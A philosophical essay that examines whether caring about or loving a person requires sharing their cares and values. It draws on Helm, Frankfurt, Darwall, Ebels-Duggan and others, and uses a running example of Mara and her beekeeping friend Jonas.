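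Even if Silvio responded only to her mood, this would not refute the thesis unless he were the same about everything else in her life. He might be indifferent to the club but lie awake over her mother's illness or her quarrel with her manager. Lopez-Cantero accepts that it would be unloving to be indifferent to all of a partner's successes, and that Helm does not require a lover to have every one of the beloved's values as a subfocus, only a pattern of emotions towards some of them. This is why the thesis is that caring about an agent consists only partly in sharing his cares, and why a single care that Mara doesn't share is not a counterexample.

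Sharing just any one of Jonas's cares is not enough, though. If Mara took an interest in his semicolons and nothing else about him, it would be odd to say that she cared about him as a being to whom things matter. There is no exact number of cares she must share, and counting them is probably the wrong approach, because a person's cares are not equally important to him. Mara can ignore the cricket team without missing much of Jonas's life, but she will miss a great deal by ignoring the bees if they are his main reason for getting up in the morning.

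A reasonable standard is that she should be ready to respond to his cares roughly according to how important they are to him, so far as she knows about them and has the time. Helm's remarks about priorities support this standard, though he doesn't propose it himself. The standard would need exceptions for cares that are harmful or that conflict with her own. It also allows friends to differ, so one may know all about the bees while another goes to the cricket.

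Sharing a care can also require very little. Another colleague of Jonas's may have worked beside him for years and never asked about his hives, because bees frighten her and he has other people to talk to about them. When she hears that vandals have tipped the hives over, she is upset for him before she has seen how he is taking it, and she asks whether any of the colonies can be saved.

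## Sharing cares in love without merging two people

The colleague who is upset about the tipped hives cares about Jonas, but it would be odd to say that she loves him. Suppose Mara, after several years, does love him, as a friend or as more. Philosophers often say that love is more intimate than other kinds of concern, and many explain this by saying that the lover somehow identifies with the person she loves. But if Mara identified with Jonas by taking over his cares as her own, she would no longer be sharing them for his sake. An account of love that fits the thesis therefore has to explain how love brings them closer while they remain two separate people.

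### Love as union

Union accounts hold that people who love each other form, or want to form, a single "we". Helm's *Love* (2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several versions. Roger Scruton thinks romantic love exists once "all distinction between my interests and your interests is overcome", so that each lover acts for the sake of the couple rather than of either person alone. Robert Solomon thinks lovers redefine themselves in terms of each other until they share the interests, roles and virtues that used to make up their separate identities.

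On Robert Nozick's less demanding view, to love someone is to want to form a "we" with him and to want him to want it too. People who form a "we" pool their well-being, so that each does better or worse as the other does, and they give up the right to make certain decisions alone. They also divide up tasks. Someone who finds an interesting article may leave it for his partner because she would enjoy it more and only one of them needs to read it.

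Alan Soble objects that if lovers' interests fuse, neither can care about the other for the other's sake. If Mara gives up a trip to Japan to pay for Jonas's new hives, she makes a sacrifice, because she loses something and he gains. If their interests were fused, she would only be moving money from one pocket to another. She couldn't be selfish either, since anything she kept for herself would also be his.

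Some union theorists welcome this result because they find concern for other people puzzling, and think it is easier to understand if other people's interests have become part of our own. Jennifer Whiting, quoted in the encyclopedia, calls this sort of explanation "unnecessary and potentially objectionable colonization". It makes Mara's concern for Jonas depend on his relation to her, when it ought to depend on Jonas himself.

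Soble's objection is strongest against Scruton's version. Two people can pool their well-being, as Nozick describes, and remain distinct. If Jonas's bad winter spoils Mara's year, she can still tell that the bees he lost were his and not hers. Even the man who leaves the article for his partner has to know that her interests differ from his.

Marilyn Friedman proposes a more moderate union, a federation in which lovers act together for many purposes but remain separate agents. Mara could make sacrifices for Jonas within such a federation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Love* points out that allowing for concern for another's sake doesn't explain what that concern is. So a moderate union theorist still needs a theory of caring.

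### Love as concern

Robust concern accounts, one of which Soble defends, begin with caring. In Gabriele Taylor's definition, quoted by Helm, someone who loves another person wants to benefit her and be with her. The lover wants these things for their own sake, and because he believes she has characteristics that make them worthwhile. On this account, Mara and Jonas remain two people with separate interests, so she can make sacrifices for him.

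Frankfurt treats love as a matter of the will rather than of feeling or opinion. In the conditions Whiting quotes from him, love is above all a disinterested concern for the well-being of a particular person, not of an instance of a type. The lover also identifies with the beloved, and love is not a matter of choice. Frankfurt thinks self-love meets these conditions best, because people rarely want their own good as a means to something else and no one's interests are closer to them than their own. Parents' love for their children comes next. He says his children are precious to him because he loves them, not the other way round.

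Frankfurt doesn't think romantic love fits this ideal. *Frankfurt and Romantic Love* objects that romantic love is no less valuable than parental love, just valuable differently. Helm (2010) argues in *Love as Intimate Identification* that what we feel for young children differs in kind from the love we can have for adults and is therefore the wrong model.

The parental model doesn't suit even a parent's own child for long. Whiting imagines a stockbroker whose teenage daughter wants to be a philosopher. To love her well, he has to set aside both his own worries about money and the help she could give at home with her brother, and find out what she wants for herself, which a baby's father seldom has to do.

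Helm mainly objects that concern accounts can't distinguish love from compassion. When Mara knelt beside the injured cyclist, she wanted him to be all right for his own sake. She could have wanted this more strongly, or for longer, without loving him. Taylor adds a desire for the other person's company, and other philosophers add affection, commitment or trust. But Helm observes that we also feel affection for pets and commitment to a sick neighbour, and we may trust a politician. He thinks these attitudes differ from those in love, and that we can't describe the difference without mentioning love. He also asks why love's components should occur together if each can exist without the others.

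The first of these points is weaker than the second. Attitudes that can occur separately may still make up love when they occur together. But a list of attitudes doesn't explain what makes them a single attitude to one person. Monique Wonderly, who accepts much of the concern account, suggests adding attachment. In romantic love, at least, the other person has to be important to me as well as important for his own sake.

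Attachment separates love from compassion, but Helm thinks love also involves an interest in who the other person is. Mara's compassion for the cyclist would be satisfied once he could walk again, whatever he then did with his life. If she loves Jonas, she cares what kind of life he leads.

Helm argues that union and concern theories of love both wrongly assume that concern can be intimate only if it ties its object to the lover's own identity. Union theorists accept this and let the lover absorb the beloved's interests. Concern theorists try to avoid this, but they describe a concern so general that we could have it for a stranger. Frankfurt is hard to place because he combines disinterested concern with identification. Helm lists him among the concern theorists in the encyclopedia, but in *Personal Love and Intimacy* he cites Frankfurt's remarks about lovers' interests alongside Scruton's.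 Helm proposes that Mara can have the same kind of concern for Jonas's identity as she has for her own, without making his identity part of hers.

### Values, pride and shame

Helm uses "identity" to mean a person's values, which are the cares that help define the life worth living for him. Not every care is a value. Someone may care about good food, and his life may go better because of it, but he doesn't judge the worth of his life by what he eats.

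Pride and shame help show which of a person's cares are values. Helm says that he might be displeased with a haircut, or even embarrassed by it, but not ashamed of it unless there was some special story behind it. Jonas cares about semicolons and winces when he finds a misplaced one in something he wrote, but he thinks no less of himself. He would be ashamed, though, if he were too lazy to treat his hives for mites and the mites spread to another beekeeper's colonies, because he values being a good beekeeper.

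Most philosophers have treated pride and shame as evaluations of oneself. Taylor, for example, thinks a proud person believes her own worth has increased because something desirable belongs to her. Helm held a view of this kind in *Emotional Reason* but later rejected it. He now thinks these emotions always have a person as their focus, but that person may be someone other than oneself. On this view, being proud of someone means feeling that he is ennobled because he has notably upheld his values, and being ashamed of him means feeling that he has degraded himself by flouting them.

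These emotions commit people to further emotions, just as fear does. Helm's pride in getting tenure commits him to shame if he lets the quarterback cheat. Helm uses "self-love" to mean a pattern of such emotions focused on oneself. It has little to do with vanity, since it includes shame. When the pattern is focused on another person, it is love for that person.

On this account, anyone who can feel pride and shame can feel them about himself and about other people, and neither ability depends on the other. So Mara's love for Jonas isn't an extension of her self-love.

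### The piper's husband and the patriotic fan

Helm's pride in his wife for winning a bagpipe competition and his pride in the US soccer team look alike, because in both cases he is proud of something other people did. The table compares them with his pride in getting tenure.

| Helm is proud of | Whose life is at stake (focus) | What matters in that life (subfocus) |
|---|---|---|
| Himself, for getting tenure | His own | Being a good professor |
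| The US team, for a good World Cup | His own | Being a US citizen |
| His wife, for winning the competition | His wife's | Playing the bagpipes |

Helm's pride in his country's team is about himself, although he may never have met the players or seen them play. It also requires him to think that sporting ability is part of what makes his country worth belonging to. If he stopped valuing his citizenship, he would have no reason to be proud of the team's next win.

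He is proud of his wife because she upheld one of her values by winning. Her win needn't make him feel any better about himself. His pride commits him to other feelings about her piping, such as shame if she bribed a judge. What he should feel also depends on the rest of her life. If she missed the final to sit with a dying friend, he might have more reason to be proud of her than if she had won.

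A husband could be proud of his wife, a piper, the way the fan is proud of the team, because he likes being married to a champion. Another husband could value her piping for her sake. We could tell them apart if she gave up competitions to teach beginners because she had decided that teaching was more worthwhile. The first husband would have lost something, while the second could be proud of her when her first pupil got through a tune.

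Even the second husband values piping somewhat differently from his wife. She plays because she values piping for its own sake, not because it adds to her well-being. He values it because of its place in her life, and he doesn't have to hear what she hears in it. Yet when she is proud of herself for playing well, her pride and his both have her as their focus.

Sharing a value is closer than sharing a care in that both people's feelings have the same focus. When Jonas and Mara both fear for the bees, the focus of his fear may be the bees, while the focus of hers is Jonas. But if he is proud of having brought all four colonies through a hard winter, and she is proud of him for it, Jonas is the focus of both feelings. The two feelings are still separate, and only Jonas has done what they are both proud of.

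Lopez-Cantero doubts that a loving husband has to be proud when his wife wins. She imagines one who is tired of going to piping conventions every month and wishes his wife would at least choose a less annoying instrument, and she asks whether it would really be irrational for him to feel no pride. He could be proud of her and still hate the noise, because the two feelings have different objects. If he felt nothing when she won, that alone would count for little against his love, like Silvio's indifference to football, but it would count for much more if nothing she did ever made him proud or ashamed of her.

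### How loving differs from caring

Caring about Jonas as an agent partly means sharing his cares for his sake. On Helm's account, loving him as the person he is also involves sharing the values that make up his identity. Love still includes sharing his other cares. Helm notes that a person's well-being also depends on things they care about but don't value, so a commitment to that person extends to those things too.

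Suppose Jonas has a poor summer, fills his jars with cheap imported honey and sells it as his own. His colleague worries that he will get into trouble. So does Mara, but she is also ashamed of him, because he has always despised beekeepers who do this. She wants him to live up to his own standards again, even if nobody finds out. She might have felt contempt for a stranger who did the same thing, but she would not have been ashamed of him.

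Some beings have cares but no values, so we can share their cares but can't love them in this sense. Helm thinks a cat that has caught a bird is pleased with its success but not proud of it. He says the same of his young daughter when she learned to use the potty, although people would naturally call her proud. An owner can share her dog's care for its ball and be very fond of the dog. But Helm thinks this fondness differs in kind from our affection for a person we love, because that affection comes from a pattern that includes pride and shame.

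It is harder to draw a sharp line between caring about a person and loving her. Helm can be proud of a colleague who wins a fellowship, and he presumably doesn't love everyone in his department. He can reply that a single feeling of pride isn't a pattern. But a teacher may spend years being proud of a pupil, anxious for her and sometimes ashamed of her, always because of her schoolwork, while knowing little about the rest of her life.

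The teacher seems to share one of the pupil's values without loving her. Love would then require sharing more of a person's values and responding to their order of importance. If so, love differs from ordinary caring in kind, because it includes pride and shame, and in degree, because it takes in much more of the other person's identity. The teacher's caring includes pride and shame but doesn't take in much of the pupil's identity.

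According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska and Wonderly think Helm's account is too demanding. On their view, love differs from mere caring in making the lover emotionally vulnerable. The beloved is so central to the lover's sense of a meaningful life that the lover's ability to flourish depends on how things go for the beloved. In *Love and Other Emotions Across Time*, Tillman (2025) goes further and argues that even ideal love doesn't require shared ends or values.

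Jaworska and Wonderly's objection has some force. A man may be devastated when the grandfather who taught him to fish dies, though he had little idea what the old man thought made life worth living. It would be harsh to say that he didn't love his grandfather. Helm describes love between adults at its fullest, and may have to count this as a lesser form. But vulnerability alone isn't enough for love. A vain man might find life meaningless without a wife who listens to his stories, yet never wonder what she would like to talk about. His vulnerability shows how much he needs her, but we would have to look at something more like Helm's pattern to see whether he cared about her for her sake.

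### Explaining love in a circle

Stonestreet's review of *Love, Friendship & the Self* points out that Helm's account is circular in many places. For example, beekeeping is one of Jonas's values only if it has a place in his identity, but his identity consists of his values and the connections between them, so we can't explain either without the other.

Stonestreet grants that such circles may look vicious and can make the arguments hard to follow, but thinks they may be a strength. If it seems equally natural to say that identity comes first and that valuing does, the right answer may be "both". Lopez-Cantero quotes Helm's comparison of a person's identity to a building that people are always remodelling without a fixed plan. Builders can replace any wall while the others hold up the roof. When Jonas decided that beekeeping mattered more to him than promotion, he could rely on other values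 he already had, such as patience and a dislike of meetings. The comparison doesn't explain how people get their first values.

Helm's account of love is circular, much like the account of import and emotion. He explains love in terms of pride and shame, but he also says that we can't understand pride and shame apart from the patterns that make up love. This wouldn't help someone who understood none of these things, but it does answer the question he put to the concern theorists about what holds the parts of love together. On his view, each feeling commits the lover to other feelings about the same person.

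### Whether lovers need to identify with each other

In a 2025 article on Frankfurt in *The Monist*, Whiting asks why anyone should think that love requires identification. Frankfurt could mean that a lover's self depends on the love. He says something like this about Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter for his army. His love for each defined him, so betraying one destroyed the person he had been. But it is implausible that all love carries this risk.

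Frankfurt could instead mean only that a lover counts the beloved's interests among her own, as people do with the interests of a dog or a local team. Whiting argues that the lover's attachment would then explain why she counts those interests as hers, and identification would explain nothing further.

As an alternative, Whiting offers Iris Murdoch's description of looking out of a window, anxious and resentful, and suddenly seeing a hovering kestrel. For a moment Murdoch is aware of nothing but the kestrel, and her hurt vanity is gone. Whiting thinks that in the best kind of love, another person takes us out of ourselves in much the same way. Aristotle gives the quieter example of mothers who give up their children for others to raise. They still love their children and are content to see them do well, even if the children never know who they are.

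This criticism weakens Helm's account less than Frankfurt's. Helm calls love "intimate identification", but he means a concern for another person's identity that resembles concern for one's own. Mara's attention is still on Jonas. Helm could drop the word "identification" and keep almost all of his account.

Whiting's main example tests Helm's claim that anyone able to love others is also able to love themselves, and vice versa. In Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*, Sethe escapes from slavery and later kills her small daughter rather than let slave-hunters take the girl back. Even when Sethe is close to death during the escape, she thinks of herself as her children's mother. Many years later, a man who loves her tells her that she is her own "best thing", and the idea astonishes her. She clearly loves her children without much love for herself. But Helm's claim is about what people are able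 to feel, and slavery may have left Sethe little chance to use an ability she had.

### Love without care

Some philosophers deny that caring is essential to love. If they are right, Mara could love Jonas without sharing any of his cares, and the thesis would apply only to people who also care about those they love. David Velleman treats love as a response to the value that every person has as a rational being. In his view, this value requires at least respect, and love is a further response that lowers our emotional defences against a particular person. He denies that love aims at any result. He thinks someone whose love was a bundle of urges to care, share, please and impress would be "an interfering, ingratiating nightmare".

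In *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, Stern and Watts draw on the Danish thinkers Søren Kierkegaard and K. E. Løgstrup to defend the link between love and care. Both thinkers begin from the fact that people need one another. Løgstrup writes that we never have anything to do with another person without holding some of his life in our hands, even if it is only a passing mood. If that is true, a lover who appreciates Jonas's value but does nothing about his needs has not paid enough attention to him. Needs also differ from person to person, so responding to Jonas's needs requires attending to him in particular. Velleman has more trouble explaining why love involves this attention to a particular person, because the value he describes is the same in everyone.

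They take the worry about interference seriously. Løgstrup answers that we may have another person's well-being in our hands but not his will, so caring for him never includes taking over his own responsibilities. Kierkegaard thinks the best thing love can do for someone is to help him stand alone. Velleman's nightmare would violate both limits. Helm's account includes a similar limit, because Jonas already has his own identity and Mara's concern for it has to include respect and trust. Stern and Watts do put more weight on needs that have little to do with anyone's values, such as Jonas's need for soup when he has flu.

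Velleman also gives the example of a troublesome relative whom we love but can't bear to be with and have no wish to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we may still wish to help him, but stronger wishes to avoid him may hide this. Otherwise it is hard to see why loving him and not wanting to help him would be in tension. After a bad quarrel, Mara might not want to see Jonas or hear about his bees for months. But if she then heard that he was in hospital and felt nothing, it would be hard to say in what sense she still loved him.

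## Whether concern aims at a person's well-being or at her ends

Even if Mara cares about Jonas for his sake, it isn't obvious what she should want for him. Helm's argument relies on the premise that Jonas's well-being depends partly on how the things he cares about are doing. Darwall and Kyla Ebels-Duggan disagree with this approach for opposite reasons. Darwall thinks that concern aims at a person's well-being, which he distinguishes from what the person himself values. Ebels-Duggan thinks that love directs us to share a person's ends, not to aim at his well-being. On Darwall's view, Mara might be able to want everything that is good for Jonas without taking an interest in his bees, while on Ebels-Duggan's view she should take an interest in them whether or not they do him any good.

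### Well-being as what a caring person should want

According to Darwall's "rational care" theory, something is good for Jonas if one should want it for him for his sake, that is, insofar as one cares about him. This is a theory about the concept of well-being, so it explains what people disagree about when they argue over whether sleep, money or beekeeping is good for someone, without settling who is right.

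Most philosophers assume that if something is good for a person, he must have a reason to want it. Darwall denies that the concept of well-being implies this. A man who loathes himself may agree that a holiday would do him good, and treat that as a reason not to go. He is mistaken, but he isn't contradicting himself. Darwall instead links the concept to caring, which he compares to having an end. Someone who has an end must either take the necessary means or give up the end, and similarly Mara can't consistently care about Jonas and ignore what is good for him. In caring about Jonas, she takes him to be worth caring about. If he is, that is why his well-being gives her reasons, and she would still have them if she stopped caring.

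The theory may seem to reverse the order of explanation. Mara should want Jonas to get over his flu because that would be good for him, and her having reason to want it isn't what makes it good for him. Darwall answers by comparing concern with belief. Beliefs ought to be true, and we can understand truth without mentioning what anyone ought to believe. If well-being were like truth, concern would respond to something we could understand without mentioning what anyone ought to want. But two people who agree that it is raining can't disagree about whether "it is raining" is true, whereas two people can agree on every other fact about the deceived novelist and still disagree about what is good for him. This is a good reason to think that well-being is an evaluative concept. It doesn't show that Darwall has found the right one, since what is good for Jonas could be an evaluative matter and still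 explain why Mara should want it.

Darwall also can't define caring in terms of well-being without circularity. He replies that he needs no definition, because caring is a psychological state that we can recognise in ourselves and others, much as we recognise fear. But if caring doesn't include wanting someone to do well, Mara could in principle care deeply about Jonas without wanting him to do well at all, which is very hard to imagine.

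Whatever we think of these replies, we can't use Darwall's theory to settle whether Helm's premise is true. By Darwall's definition, the bees' living is good for Jonas if it makes sense for someone who cares about him to want them to live for his sake, and otherwise it may do him no good. To apply the definition, we would already have to know what a caring person should want, which is the point in dispute.

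### Wolf, Griffin and Raz

Wolf (2006), in *Deconstructing Welfare*, observes that Darwall gives two accounts of well-being. The first is a theory of the concept. The second is a view about what actually benefits people, on which Jonas's benefit lies in looking after the bees and seeing their worth. Darwall regards the two as logically independent, and we can accept the second without the first.

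In *Darwall on Welfare as Rational Care* (2006), James Griffin doubts that "good", "interest", "benefit" and "well-being", which Darwall uses interchangeably, all express a single concept. The doubt is reasonable. If Jonas spends his savings on rescuing the colonies, it sounds odd to say that this was in his interest, but less odd to say that his life is better for it. There may be no single answer to how well Jonas is doing, in which case Mara could be concerned about him in more than one way.

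The philosopher Joseph Raz is closer to Darwall. In *Darwall on rational care* (2006), he agrees that a life can be good for people without being the life they think is good for them or the one that satisfies their desires. They also agree that people's well-being is worth protecting because people are valuable in themselves. Raz accepts Darwall's point that people usually aim at worthwhile activities and relationships, which is different from aiming at a good life.

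But Raz (2004), in *The role of well-being*, calls it misleading to suppose, as we naturally do, that when we care about people we care about their well-being. He thinks well-being plays a much more modest part, both in our own lives and in our dealings with others, which Darwall would resist. Raz's theory of well-being helps to explain his view, since it holds that a person does well by wholeheartedly and successfully pursuing valuable relationships and goals. So while Jonas is with the bees, he is thinking about the bees, and he does well if it goes right. Someone who kept asking whether beekeeping was good for him would be thinking about something that Jonas himself rarely thinks about.

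### Doing what one values at a cost to oneself

Darwall's main evidence that values differ from well-being is that people knowingly sacrifice some of their own well-being to do things they value. He says that some of what he tries to provide for his children will have results, if at all, only decades after his death, when hardly anything could benefit him. If getting what he valued were the same as benefiting from it, he could give up one thing he valued for another, but he could end up worse off on balance only through weakness of will.

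Mark Overvold had used this thought in 1980 to argue against desire theories of well-being. Someone sacrifices himself if he freely does something that he knows will leave him worse off than another option would. On a desire theory, what is best for a person is whatever he most wants, all things considered, when he knows the relevant facts. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends, knowing exactly what will happen, is doing what he most wants. The theory therefore implies that he has done what is best for himself and so has not sacrificed himself.

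Overvold concluded that such theories count too many desires. He proposed to count only desires for things that couldn't come about at a given time unless the person existed then. The soldier's friends can go on living without him, so his wish that they live doesn't count towards his well-being. Jonas's wish that the colonies survive wouldn't count either, but his wish to bring them through the winter himself would.

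This is close to the distinction Helm's argument seems to need, between what Jonas does and what he merely hopes for. But it doesn't completely solve the problem, because the soldier may want above all to be the one who saves his friends. He has to exist to save them, so this desire does count, and again he seems to lose nothing by dying.

A more promising reply is to deny that a thing benefits someone in proportion to how much he wants it. The soldier may benefit somewhat from saving his friends, but far less than he gives up. A desire theorist could also count the desires a person has over his whole life, not only those he has when he chooses. For example, Jonas might knowingly take on an exhausting task and then long for a rest for the next ten years.

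Self-sacrifice therefore shows that a person's values aren't the same as his well-being. This is compatible with Helm's premise, which requires only that a person's well-being depends partly on how the things he cares about fare. Darwall nearly grants this when he says that helping someone realise her values is "almost always a significant part" of making her better off.

### The stranger on the train

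The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a different difficulty for desire theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined meeting a stranger on a train who tells him her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows they will never meet again. Suppose she succeeds years later and he never hears of it. If a person's life goes better whenever he gets something he wants, then her success improves Parfit's life. Parfit rejected this conclusion in a similar case, in which the stranger recovers from a disease long after he has forgotten meeting her.

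He also described a narrower theory that counts only our desires about our own lives. On this theory, things we never hear about can still be bad for us. In his example, an exile can't find out what has become of his children. One has become a petty thief and another has had a breakdown, partly because of mistakes he made in raising them. He wanted to be a good parent and has failed, so on this theory his life has gone worse.

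Jonas's bees are more like the exile's children than the stranger, because he has worked to keep them alive. The rare bumblebee on its distant island is more like the stranger. Jonas has cared about it for years, whereas Parfit felt only a passing wish, but it is still hard to believe that Jonas becomes worse off the moment the last one dies. Helm's premise is therefore plausible for what Jonas takes part in, but doubtful for some things he cares about from a distance.

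Mara could still be sorry for Jonas's sake when she reads that the bumblebee has died out. This is awkward for Darwall's definition, which implies that if her sorrow is reasonable and really is for Jonas's sake, the bumblebee's survival was good for Jonas after all. Darwall could reply that she is only showing respect for something Jonas values. But her sorrow is about Jonas, and she would have had no reason to feel it if he had lost interest in bumblebees.

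Suppose Jonas dies, and Mara, who still finds bees boring, spends three weekends looking for somebody who will treat his colonies well. She seems to do this for his sake, even if she doesn't believe it does him any good. If so, wanting something for a person's sake is broader than wanting it as a benefit to him.

Helm can accept this more easily than Darwall can. In his essay for Big Questions Online, Helm reasons that if what we value partly makes us who we are, loving someone has to involve concern for what that person values. That argument rests on who Jonas is, so it applies even if the bees do him no good.

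### What theories of well-being imply for Mara

Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three groups. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain count. Desire theorists hold that a person does well by getting what he wants, usually with restrictions like those Overvold and Parfit discussed. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whatever they want.

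If hedonism is true, Mara can be like the pleaser and still care about everything that is good for Jonas. She will often do what the sharer would do, because Jonas checks the hives every week in summer and she could hardly hide dead colonies from him. But if he would get as much pleasure from a cheaper hobby that gave him fewer bad nights, she should hope he takes it up, even if the suggestion would appall him. Hedonism is therefore the theory that most directly threatens the thesis. Its main attraction is that it explains why a man who brought every colony through the winter and hated every minute of it would not be having a good life. But other theories can explain this too, by counting enjoyment as one good among several.

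On a desire theory that counts Jonas's desires about his own life, Mara should want him to succeed with the bees, and want it more the more it matters to him. The theory strongly supports Helm's premise. It has more trouble with wants that have little to do with what a person cares about. If Jonas craves another coffee, Mara would have to treat satisfying that craving as a small part of his well-being.

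On an objective-list theory, beekeeping is good for Jonas because looking after living things well is an achievement, and perhaps because he learns a good deal from the bees. His caring about them plays a smaller role. If achievement is on the list, learning the cello might benefit him just as much, and if friendship ranks first, Mara may think he would be better off spending his Sundays with people. To make his own concerns count, the theory needs to add that a good benefits a person more, or only, if he cares about it. Parfit considered a view that combines value and caring in this way, and Raz's wholehearted pursuit of valuable goals also combines them. Such a view supports Helm's premise for anything that is both worthwhile and important to Jonas, including beekeeping.

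So the premise is false only if hedonism or something very like it is true. Many philosophers reject hedonism because of cases like the neighbour who deceives Jonas about his hives. But a hedonist can consistently say that the deceived Jonas has lost nothing, and the argument for the thesis gives her no independent reason to change her mind.

### Sharing ends instead of promoting well-being

In *Against Beneficence* (2008), Ebels-Duggan avoids this dispute by giving well-being a much smaller role. Stern and Watts list her with Velleman among the philosophers who separate love from seeking another person's good. But on her view, unlike Velleman's, love directs us to act. *A Good Friend Will Help You Move a Body* (Koltonski 2016) explains and defends her account, on which loving someone as "a full-fledged agent" directs us to share his ends and pursue them with him.

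The person we love decides which ends these are. Ebels-Duggan calls this "selection authority". Because Jonas has chosen beekeeping, Mara has a reason to help with it that she doesn't have for the many other worthwhile hobbies she could support. His authority covers only permissible projects, and it doesn't require her to adopt his project as her own. In Ebels-Duggan's example, your brother wants to write a novel. His end gives him a reason to invent characters and develop a plot, but it gives you a reason not to drop in unannounced while he is writing, and perhaps to read his drafts. You aren't trying to write the novel, and rewriting a chapter for him wouldn't help him do what he set out to do.

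Raz calls such ends "agency goals", meaning goals that other people can help someone reach but can't reach for him. Many of Jonas's ends with the bees are agency goals. If Mara secretly did all the feeding and mite treatments while he was at work, the colonies might thrive, but she would have taken over what he wanted to do. The winter when he was depressed was different, because he couldn't feed the bees himself and he also wanted them alive.

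The view has its roots in Kant, who described the duty of beneficence as a duty to make other people's ends our own so long as they aren't immoral. He held that other people decide what belongs to their happiness, although we may decline to help with things we don't think will make them happy. He also held that we can't do a sane adult a kindness by forcing on him a gift that fits only our own idea of happiness. Ebels-Duggan objects to the idea that a lover should be a benefactor, who works out what would be good for the other person and tries to bring it about. Her objection therefore doesn't apply to beneficence in Kant's sense.

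Christine Korsgaard, whom Koltonski quotes, finds two attitudes in Kant's view of friendship. Love moves us to pursue another person's ends, and "respect reminds you that she must determine what those ends are". According to Stohr's *Kantian Friendship* (2022), Kant thought that trust and mutual respect were important in friendship and difficult to maintain, and that intimacy encourages friends to reveal themselves to each other. Jonas must reveal himself in this way if Mara is to share his ends.

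If Ebels-Duggan is right, we can reach part of the thesis without any premise about well-being, but only part, because her account is about reasons for action. Suppose you promptly read every draft of your brother's novel, then feel nothing when the last publisher turns it down. You have done everything his end gave you reason to do, yet you haven't shared his care.

Ends also differ from cares. Jonas cares about the bumblebee on the island but has no end concerning it, because there is nothing he can do. He may also have the end of clearing out the garage by Friday without caring about the garage at all. Mara could help him with the garage, but if she cares about him, it would be stranger for her to be indifferent to the bumblebee than to the garage.

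### Who decides how to pursue an end

Mara can share an end with Jonas and still disagree with him about how to pursue it. Suppose one of his colonies is weak in the autumn. He could unite it with a stronger one, or try to nurse it through the winter on its own. Mara thinks he should unite them. The choice is partly technical, but it also depends on whether he cares more about next year's honey or about keeping this particular queen. Koltonski points out that many decisions about how to pursue an end also make the end more definite and settle how important it is compared with others. We might therefore leave such decisions to the person whose end it is.

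Koltonski concludes that in some reasonable disagreements, Mara should act on Jonas's judgment even if she is right. She doesn't have to believe he knows more than she does. She helps him nurse the colony because it is his decision, and on another occasion he may have to defer to her. He extends this argument to some moral disagreements, where it is much harder to accept.

In a later chapter, *Friendship and Practical Reason*, Koltonski argues more generally that caring for a friend as an agent involves more than a concern to benefit her. A friend's projects, aims and relationships give her reasons, and we ought to respond to those reasons when we decide what to do. They can conflict with our reasons to benefit her and sometimes take priority over them. Suppose Jonas's sister has to be at the hospital at six in the morning, and he asks to borrow Mara's car. A night's sleep would do him more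 good than driving, and his sister could take a taxi. But he wants to be with her, and it would be odd for Mara, as his friend, to refuse him the car so that he could sleep.

Altruism towards an agent may mean caring about how good her life is, about whether she can achieve her own goals, or about doing what she says. Concern for how good a life is comes naturally towards beings who can't run their own lives, such as infants. Concern for an agent's goals suits people who are about as capable as we are, and doing what she says suits someone more capable whom we have good reason to trust. Since Mara and Jonas are equals, concern for each other's goals seems to fit them best. This also shows why Koltonski's deference isn't obedience, since neither friend is in charge of the other.

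Concern for a person's well-being and concern for her ends can occur together, and the second would be strange by itself. If Jonas has a fever of 40 degrees, Mara is right to think about his temperature before his goals. And if she cared only about his achieving whatever goals he had, she could help by persuading him to want less, for example, to hope only that one hive will still be standing in April. Mara should care about the ends Jonas actually has, not just how many of his ends he achieves.

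### Sharing goods

A third option is that friends should share goods, rather than well-being or ends. Jonas chose beekeeping because he thinks it is worthwhile, not the other way around. On this view, Mara should respond to what is good about beekeeping, as Jonas does. This would explain why friends try to get each other to see the point of the things they love. It would also explain why Mara might be worried, and not just puzzled, if Jonas announced that he would spend his weekends counting blades of grass.

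The view fits friends who have an interest in common. Mara is a harder case, because bees bore her. She can accept that beekeeping is worthwhile and still see very little of what Jonas sees in it. If she did come to see it, she might become the bee-lover, but that wouldn't make her care about the bees for his sake. The view explains why Jonas's ends deserve her support better than it explains what it is to share them.

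### Jonas's hillside apiary

The views differ most when a person's ends are bad for him. Suppose Jonas decides to breed a strain of bee that can survive cold, wet winters in the hills. Every Saturday he will drive an hour to a hillside where he keeps twelve colonies and record how each is doing. The work will take about fifteen years. If it succeeds, it will mainly help hill farmers who have never heard of him, and he may not live to see much of the result. He will have less money, less sleep and less time for his friends. He knows all this and thinks the work is worth it. Mara also thinks it is worthwhile, but she believes that on balance it will make his life worse, and we can suppose she is right. He asks her to help with the Saturday records.

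| View | What Mara should do | What the view costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Try to interest him in something pleasanter, unless giving up would make him more miserable | His own reasons for doing the work count for nothing |
| Desire theory without restrictions | Help, since the work is what he most wants | She has to deny that he is giving anything up |
| Objective-list theory | Weigh his achievement against his health and friendships, which here means hoping that he stops | How much he cares about the work may make little difference |
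| Rational care | Hope for his sake that he stops | Her care for him gives her no reason to want what he most wants, except for the good it does him |
| Shared ends | Help | Her worry about his sleep has to come from somewhere else |
| Shared goods | Help, because the work is worthwhile | She would have no such reason if she couldn't see the point of it |

Darwall can accept that Mara has good reasons to help, including respect for Jonas and the usefulness of hardier bees, and deny only that these reasons come from caring about Jonas. But this divides her attitude in an unnatural way. Suppose that the first winter kills nine of the twelve colonies, and Jonas has to start again. If Mara's care were only for his well-being, it should make her partly relieved, because he might now give up. She may well feel some relief, but if she felt nothing else, Jonas could fairly complain that she hadn't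 understood what had happened to him.

The shared-ends view has the opposite flaw. Jonas hasn't made sleeping well or seeing his friends one of his ends, and he has decided that the hillside comes first. If Mara had reason only to promote the ends he has adopted, his exhaustion would concern her only when it threatened the records. An assistant might think like that, but we expect a friend to care about his exhaustion for his sake. Ebels-Duggan could answer that nearly everyone has health and friendship among his ends, even if he neglects them. This helps with ordinary cases, but it also makes her view look more like one about well-being.

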